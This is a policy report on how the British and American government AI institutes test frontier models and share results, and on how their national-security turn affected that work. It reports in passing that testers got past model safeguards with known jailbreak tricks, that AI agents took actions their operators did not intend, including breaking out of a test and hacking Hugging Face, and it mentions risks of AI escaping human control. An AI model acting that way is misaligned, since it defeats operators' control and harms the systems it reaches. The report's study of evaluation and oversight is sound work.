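# How the national-security turn of government AI institutes affects what states share, accept and test together

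## What does it mean for one government to rely on another's AI tests?

Since November 2023, several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable models, which people use in nearly every country. Most governments therefore have to judge models that their own officials often cannot examine before launch. They can try to get access to a model and test it themselves, or they can use another government's testing in their own decisions (cross-border reliance).

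Two institutes have led this work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The new names came with more emphasis on national security, and in 2026 the United States moved part of its model testing into a classified process. To understand how this shift affected cooperation, we first need to know how governments relied on each other before it.

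### What a test consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It is one of several kinds of AI test. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four areas for its new institute's early tests: abilities that would help a malicious user, harms to society such as manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and behaviour that might let a system escape human control.

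To test a model before launch, outside testers need its developer to give them access, and this pre-release access is mostly voluntary. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a testing agreement with leading companies in November 2023, The Independent reported that the deal was voluntary, though Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably have to follow. The UK government said its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US AI Safety Institute got access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Under such arrangements, the developer has a large say in which governments see a model, which version they see and for how long.

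The next requirement is a set of tasks. AISI's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a random string, the "flag", in a target computer system and the model has to find it through a chain of cyber operations. A program can mark the attempt by checking whether the model produced the string. The American and British institutes described the method in a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Expert reviewers rate the skill each task requires on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 1 calls for the skills of a technical person with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, level 2 for those of an apprentice with one to three years in the profession, level 4 for those of an expert, and levels 5 and 6 for those of a nation state. Some tasks come from public competitions, where human contestants' results help reviewers judge the difficulty. AISI keeps others private,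 partly because public tasks may already be in a model's training data.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Asking a chatbot a plain question understates what a determined user could get from it, so testers turn the model into an agent. They give it a task and a list of software tools. The model proposes a command, a program runs it in a sealed virtual machine, and the model uses the output to choose the next step. The institutes scored cyber tasks by "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. More effort usually brings a higher score. UK AISI showed in mid-2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and even the apparent speed of progress. Refusals lower scores. Anthropic explained in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* that a model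 with safety training may decline a dangerous question it could have answered, so its staff used internal techniques to get answers without refusals.

Last, someone has to decide what score would be cause for concern. Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" in advance for the same model. If the model crossed one, the company planned to convene a council of its own officers and outside experts to decide on further tests or stronger protections. The government institutes set no such thresholds in their 2024 reports. They published measurements and warned readers not to take them as a sign that a model was fit for release. A foreign government that relies on such a report therefore has to set its own threshold.

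### How the institutes and their network began

Both institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British one grew out of a team first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The White House placed the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. Both had small staffs. The British institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

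The summit also produced the first plan for governments to rely on each other's tests. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies recognised a division of work. Each government would ensure that outside testers evaluated the frontier models developed in its own country. It would then share the outcomes with other countries where developers planned to deploy the model, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". That condition let any government withhold a result. Countries where a model is used also kept the right to protect their own citizens, so no government promised to treat a foreign test as final.

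National security was part of the plan for government AI testing from the start. The Bletchley participants named it first among the risks to test for, ahead of safety and harm to society. In the founding paper for its AI institute, the British government argued that only governments could run national-security tests, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "our national security concerns and the concerns of our broader society" when she signed a memorandum with British technology secretary Michelle Donelan on 1 April 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

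According to the UK government's published summary of that memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also explore staff exchanges and share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a developer's contract with one institute restricts what it may share, the memorandum does not override that contract.

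On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the same ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. It committed them to cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity" and to making their technical methods work together. They would exchange or jointly build tests and share information about models' capabilities, limits and risks "as appropriate". They also stated an ambition to form an international network, and TIME reported that Raimondo announced one at the summit. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Italy and Germany signed in Seoul but did not join the network at that stage, while Kenya joined without having signed. That November, nine countries and the European Union sent experts to San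 Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name.

All of these texts are statements of intent. None gives one government a right to another's test results or obliges a developer to give a second country access to a model.

### Sharing, acceptance and joint testing

Sharing means only that one government receives another's test results. The clearest early case concerned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Anthropic disclosed that the British institute had tested a near-final version before launch and passed its results to the US AI Safety Institute under the April memorandum. The American institute did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until two months after the release, so it was learning about a Californian company's model from the British institute. Anthropic did not publish the British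 results or describe what the American institute did with them.

Acceptance goes further, because a government acts on another's findings without repeating the test. Two cases from spring 2026 concern Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company gave only to selected partners. The UK's AISI had access and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On 30 April, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), issued advice to Australian organisations that named the British work and relied on it. ASD told them that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in some runs. It also passed on AISI's caution that the simulated networks had no active defenders, and concluded from this that well-run existing defences still slow such attacks down.

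Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it. Officials were judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and their contacts with AI companies. Singapore's cybersecurity agency was due to write that day to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, asking them to review their defences. The ministry did not name the evaluations it had read, so the Australian advice is stronger evidence that another government accepted a British result. Both countries used outside evaluations as one input among several, and they could do so because someone with access had published the results.

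Joint testing means that two or more governments test the same model and compare what they find, which can reveal differences in how they ran the tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first exercise in October and November 2024 and described the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made freely available. On a set of school mathematics problems, their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three used the same general prompting method. Singapore had measured 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to small technical choices about how each team's software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model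 write. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British.

On a reading-comprehension test, the teams got different scores because they prompted the model differently. The American team spent extra time refining its prompts and had the model reason step by step. Its score was 82.7 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom.

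The institutes chose these easy tests on an open model to study procedure. Even so, a minister who had seen only Singapore's first figure would have mistaken the effect of a software setting for a fact about the model. The three teams could correct the error because they had access to one another's code and logs, which a government that receives only a summary does not have.

### The two joint tests of late 2024

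The American and British institutes then tested two unreleased models together: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, launched on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests on the same model during the same limited period of access, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Both gave their findings to the developer before launch. Within weeks, US AISI and UK AISI published summaries titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each with a long technical report.

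The Americans relied mainly on public test sets and the British largely on private ones. Both judged whether a model added anything new by comparing it with models already on the market. The figures in brackets below are for the best of those existing models.

| Area and tester | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US AI Safety Institute | 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
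| Cyber, AISI | Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47, of which 32 were private | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, US AI Safety Institute | Public set, where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, AISI | Private tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning, AISI | Private tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The US AI Safety Institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of them, but with software tools it slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model did about as well as the best earlier models and also improved with tools. AISI withheld its own biology findings both times, saying it was not publishing them "at this time". The institutes also attacked the safeguards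 meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests, but only for Sonnet. The US institute got past them in most cases with publicly known tricks, and the British institute did so routinely with both public and private ones.

Most of the differences in the table are small given how few tasks they are based on. The clearest gain was o1's on the American cyber set, where it solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems. Even so, the margin of error was about eight percentage points either way. The British apprentice-level figures are less certain. AISI gave the upgraded Sonnet 36% in the first report and 46% in the second. The first report counted 14 tasks at that level and the second 13, so one more success and one fewer task could explain the whole change. The o1 technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also gives two scores for o1, 46% in its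 opening list of findings and 36% in its results section. The official summary uses 36%. Outside readers can find these problems because the institutes published the detail.

The testers also reported limits. The version of o1 they tested made errors when calling software tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their agents to help it recover. They made no claims about other versions of the model. AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time available. Few of AISI's tasks went beyond apprentice level, and none reached the level of a nation state.

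American security agencies were already involved in this work. Specialists from the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts at the cyber tasks and advised on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. A civilian institute ran the American tests and published the results under its own name, while an ally tested the same model alongside it.

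The mild results of the two exercises seriously weaken them as a baseline for later change. Neither model did much that existing ones could not, and a government gives away little by announcing that a new system solves a third of apprentice-level problems. Reporting that a model can carry an attack through 32 steps could give away more. The openness of 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how either government would have handled an alarming result at the time, and AISI was already keeping its biology findings private when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

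## What did the 2025 renamings change?

About two months after the test of o1, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contains neither "safety" nor "security". Kyle shortened the British institute's list of risks and promised to share research with allies, while Lutnick kept the American institute's testing role and added competition with other states.

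### Britain's reasons

Kyle gave his reasons three times in ten days. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the Munich speech, gives the first account. On 24 February, he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology (Kyle, 2025).

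Each time he named the same risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI was already testing whether AI models could help people with weapons and hacking. It would set up a criminal misuse team to research the crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Among other things, the team would study how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children and how to stop them.

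Kyle also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", in the words of the press release. He told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely). He presented this to Parliament as no change, saying that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That fits the two joint tests of late 2024, in which neither institute measured bias, but it fits the founding plan of 2023 less well, because the government listed harms to society as one of four areas for early tests.

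Another of those four areas was behaviour that might let an AI system escape human control. The press release did not mention this, but ten days later Kyle did in both the statement and the letter, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but said the government must not ignore them.

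The listed partners were mostly security bodies. AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's science organisation), the National Cyber Security Centre (the national technical authority on cyber security) and the newer Laboratory for AI Security Research. Some of this work was already under way. Kyle told Onwurah that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory to assess what advanced models can do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses. American security agencies had also advised on the o1 test when both institutes still had "safety" in their names.

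Two of the three texts mention allies. In the press release, Kyle said the renewed focus would protect citizens of Britain and its allies. In the statement to Parliament, he promised that AISI's research "will be shared with our allies". This commits Britain to sharing, but with a smaller group than under the Bletchley plan, which had covered every country where a developer meant to deploy the model. Many of those countries are not British allies.

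### What Lutnick added

Lutnick kept CAISI inside NIST and kept model testing among its tasks. In his statement of 3 June, he said it would lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. These priorities are close to the British list, but Lutnick also gave CAISI tasks that Kyle had not given AISI. It would assess adversaries' AI systems, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also quotes the plan for CAISI to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research.

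| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to test for | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Models escaping human control | A risk of the future that the government cannot ignore | Not among the named risks |
| Foreign models | Test models from any country, open or closed | Assess adversaries' systems |
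| Other governments | Share research with allies | Resist foreign regulation of American technology |
| International standards | No mention | Ensure US dominance |
| Companies | New agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services | CAISI as industry's main contact in government |

The word "demonstrable" may matter most for what CAISI tests. It is much easier to demonstrate that a model helps a novice break into a server than that a future model would resist its operators, so a strict reading of the word would give research on the second risk low priority. Kyle, by contrast, wanted the institute to study such risks while their extent was still unknown.

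The clauses on regulation and standards matter more to other governments. An official in Brussels or Seoul who reads a CAISI report on an American model knows that the same body has orders to resist foreign rules on American technology. The measurements may be sound, but the official has a new reason to ask how CAISI chose the tests and what it left out.

Kyle was also concerned with rivalry. He told Parliament that the democratic world had to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI", and he listed economic growth among the reasons for the policy. But he wrote of a lead that democracies would share, while Lutnick wrote of American dominance. Kyle also praised US companies for taking security risks seriously, but said that Britain still had to examine every model, whatever its origin.

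Neither man announced that his institute would publish less, keep results secret or shut out foreign testers. The American side imposed those restrictions later, through separate decisions.

### Did the British institute's work stay the same?

AISI's later publications and grants suggest that it gave up little when it was renamed. Kyle said in Munich that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", which was not literally true, because he was announcing a new team that day. He also told Onwurah that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from everywhere. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, was more careful. He said that its focus "from the start has been on security" and that the new team and closer ties with the security services were "the next stage".

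Most of AISI's published testing does concern security. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that then ran AISI, said in its July 2026 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The department called AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* a key achievement of the year and described it as a review of what the best systems can do in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. AISI has also kept Kyle's promise to look at models from everywhere. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

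Under its new name, AISI finished and publicised a study of harm to society. The study, published in the journal *Science*, used large experiments to examine how conversational AI persuades people. Research on persuasion is a good test of whether the narrower list of risks had any effect, because a chatbot that changes people's political opinions fits none of the examples Kyle gave. The work may have begun before February 2025, so it does not prove that AISI would start such a project today.

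The evidence on human control is stronger, because AISI put new money into research on it. Soon after the change of name, AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that Hogarth listed "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems" among the fund's purposes, along with resistance to misuse. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was also funding research through the Alignment Project, a consortium that would distribute up to £27 million, not all of it AISI's own money (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that pursue the goals people set for them, without harmful side effects. Narayan added that AISI itself was studying abilities that could help a model evade human control, and how inclined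 models are to act against their operators' intentions.

By late 2026 this was no longer a side subject. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in a series of incidents over the summer, AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these incidents, and AISI had reported one or more of its own. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks the best models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend.

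AISI's two directors then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and published the letter on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he based this on AISI's research, and the figures it gives are for hacking. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months, had cut that estimate to under five months by February, and found that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. A measurement from AISI's security work had thus become evidence in an argument about losing control of AI, a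 subject the February 2025 press release did not mention.

Kyle's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the subjects AISI studies. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how the institute divides its staff and computing power among those subjects, and a list of publications would not show an unannounced shift towards cyber work.

### Money, staff and ministers

AISI's research budget fell after the renaming, although governments often spend more on what they make a matter of national security. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for the institute in its multi-year spending plans of 2025. In a budget memorandum of May 2026, DSIT (2026) put AISI's research spending for 2026–27 at £60 million, £9 million or 13% less than the final figure for the year before. The department's total research budget rose by 3.5% over the same period. DSIT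 attributed the cut to the spending plans. The £240 million matches the 2026–27 figure, at £60 million a year, if it covers the four years for which the government set research budgets. Ministers had therefore settled on the lower level within months of the renaming. The department also cautioned that its research figures are not firm commitments, and it has since lost responsibility for the institute.

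AISI grew from two dozen researchers in February 2024 to over a hundred technical staff by the department's 2026 annual report. In October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred", which is too imprecise to show whether the smaller budget has slowed hiring.

Responsibility for AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Burnham's government announced the move in July 2026 in *Machinery of Government changes*, as part of a reorganisation that broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Ministers moved AISI together with AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI, and the reason they gave was to speed up the use of AI across government rather than to strengthen security. The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit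 from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

Later documents suggest that the transfer went ahead. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that in September the science committee addressed its letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Later that month, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung had, for personal reasons, given up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, but probably only because nobody had updated the page.

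AISI's legal position has stayed the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Changing that would take legislation. They describe AISI's remit as that of a security research body, so ministers would have to widen it before AISI could, for example, help build up Britain's private testing industry. They also doubt that AISI can count on companies' goodwill, after the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from it for a time. Ministers' international plans for AISI differ greatly from Lutnick's aim for American standards. Narayan said in his October speech that AISI would help shape a "collective understanding of technical standards" as Britain prepared for its G20 presidency in 2027.

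### What CAISI did with its new remit

CAISI has followed Lutnick's instructions closely in at least one respect, by publishing critical assessments of Chinese models. Its links with the security agencies predate the renaming, since the US AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS taskforce with them in November 2024, under the previous president. The sharpest break with the past came in 2026, well after the renaming, when the US government stopped CAISI from publishing its test results.

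MacKenzie noted in June 2025 that the president's budget proposal would maintain funding for AI research, but this covered AI research in general and does not show what CAISI would get. The renaming would have been a convenient time for Lutnick to close the institute, but he gave it a longer list of duties instead. This is some evidence that the administration wanted the institute's testers for its own purposes.

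### Criticism and welcome

AI Now, a New York research institute that is often critical of the technology industry, objected to the British change. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that this was dangerous in itself, because such models have security flaws and adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She also warned AISI that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could lead to a model being declared safe before it was ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

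Part of this goes beyond what Kyle announced. He gave the defence laboratory the job of helping assess models, and said nothing in these texts about the armed forces adopting them. AISI also does not certify models or decide on their release. Hogarth's remark that security had been the focus from the start also partly answers this, since it implies the new partners joined work already under way.

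Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to dismiss. The UK government used the press release that renamed AISI to announce an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. In it, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he looked forward to helping government agencies with Claude and promised to keep working with AISI on evaluations. A separate unit in the department made the deal, which gives AISI some distance from it. But the government wanted Anthropic as a supplier while also testing its models, and it could test them before launch only with the company's consent. Onwurah's committee was still worried about the voluntary system in September 2026. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face that July, she asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough.

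In a July 2025 opinion article, Paulo Carvao of Harvard Kennedy School called the American change a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasises "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first (Carvao, 2025). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, saw the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie, writing for the group, quotes him as saying that CAISI's attention to security flaws and to the risks of both domestic and foreign models showed that the administration understood innovation and security must go together.

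Carson and Carvao are each right about a different part of Lutnick's statement. Carson's reading fits the clauses on testing, since CAISI went on examining models for dangerous abilities from inside the same civilian agency. Carvao's reading fits the clauses on foreign regulation and standards, which Carson's welcome does not address. Those clauses matter most to anyone abroad who wants to use CAISI's findings. Carson did add the condition that Congress give CAISI the resources and authority for its mission. CAISI turned out to be weaker in authority than in resources, and within a year or so other parts of the US government were deciding what it could publish.

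## Which test results are now secret, and who decides?

A government can keep a test result from the public by classifying it, so that only people with clearance who need it for their work may see it. It can also decline to publish the result, as AISI did with its biology findings in 2024. Officials can later release an unclassified result, or show it to a colleague abroad, without declassifying it first. In the United States, nuclear results are classified, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking skills as well. In both countries, much of the other material the public cannot see is unclassified, but officials or companies have chosen to withhold it.

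### Nuclear, chemical and biological tests

The TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US AI Safety Institute chaired, gave American security agencies a formal place in model testing from November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's work ranged from nuclear, chemical and biological security to cyber and conventional military capabilities. Its members were to develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking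 part. NIST did not say which of the taskforce's findings the public would see.

Tests of AI models for nuclear risks were secret from the start. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. A chatbot's correct answer could therefore be secret, and only cleared specialists can judge whether it is correct. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency and Anthropic have also built a filter that flags worrying nuclear conversations, and Anthropic has published figures on how well it works.

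Britain has published nothing comparable on nuclear risks. The two joint reports of 2024 included no tests for them, and Kyle did not list nuclear weapons among AISI's subjects when he renamed it.

By contrast, no general order makes chemical and biological results secret. CAISI's mandate in these areas is still to run unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is CAISI's latest name, adopted in the autumn of 2026 after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) described the order's effects at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. CAISI kept the duties that Lutnick had given it and had issued nearly all its assessments under the older name.

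CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model with downloadable weights, shows how CAISI handles biology in practice. The testers asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions, then published how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. They found that it answered more of the questions than the American models did. But the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a reader cannot tell from it whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The report contains no test of chemical weapons.

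CAISI may have measured accuracy and withheld the result, or it may never have run that test. Accuracy is the more important figure for a downloadable model because, as CAISI itself points out, people who run one on their own machines can remove its refusals. The American institute was more open in 2024, when it published scores for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on practical laboratory questions.

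AISI has moved slightly the other way, since its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology. The report gives other governments an overview of the field, but that is less useful to an official deciding about one model.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The largest change concerns hacking. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a secret test and a voluntary scheme for early access to models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026, section 3). They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

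The agencies first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that testers use to compare models. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

They then had to set a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director has the final say after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department. NIST, the civilian standards agency, has a right to be heard when the others design the test, but its director is not on the list of people the NSA's director must consult for this decision. The wording used for the decision, "such a determination", could mean the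 threshold itself or the verdict on a given model, and commentators generally read it as covering both.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That limited release comes before the public launch, so the government could see a model well before most customers do. An earlier draft of the order reportedly set the period at 90 days. Rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure protect the developer's secrets as well as the state's, so some details of a test could stay private even if nobody had classified them.

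The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Section 3 does not mention allied governments, but the early-access policy soon affected when AISI could see new American models.

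Under the last clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a new model. That limit applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer would have that in mind. The law firm Ropes & Gray also warned clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

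### What the order leaves open

The order defines a covered frontier model only as one that passes a test the public cannot see. Ropes & Gray concluded that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify. Developers also cannot comment on the criteria beforehand, although companies usually can when a US agency sets a standard. The Congressional Research Service said the order does not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, or what resources they should have. The agencies must pay for everything from existing budgets.

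Section 3 also does not require an unclassified summary of any result, set a date after which a result stops being secret, or give criteria for trusted partners. It covers only hacking, so a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyber-attacks would not become a covered frontier model.

Three days later, Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Any system they adopt must be reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect data centres and advanced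 AI technology. This help could include joint testing and research.

The memorandum matters for secrecy because it makes the testers customers as well. The NSA decides which models count as dangerously good at hacking, and it is also among the agencies that Trump wants to equip with the best models available. An agency that plans to use a model's abilities has reason not to describe them in public, apart from any worry about criminals. Nothing published so far shows that this has influenced a decision about a test result, but the order has no safeguard against it.

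### The instruction to stop publishing

The order created a new secret process but did not forbid CAISI to publish its own unclassified work. Officials forbade that separately. Public information about CAISI's testing had already begun to shrink in May 2026, soon after the institute announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major American developer was now taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

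On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. Public reporting was to pause while the government put the executive order into effect. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Claude Mythos Preview for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

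Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, and he may already have been helping to run CAISI by then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, to manage CAISI jointly with him. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. If these reports are right, CAISI's own minister contributed to its loss of control over its publications by inviting White House officials to help manage it.

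The scheme for testing covered frontier models is largely secret. In early August, a White House official said the government had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order required secrecy only for the benchmark, not for the voluntary scheme's rules, such as who may apply and how long a review takes.

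### What CAISI has published since

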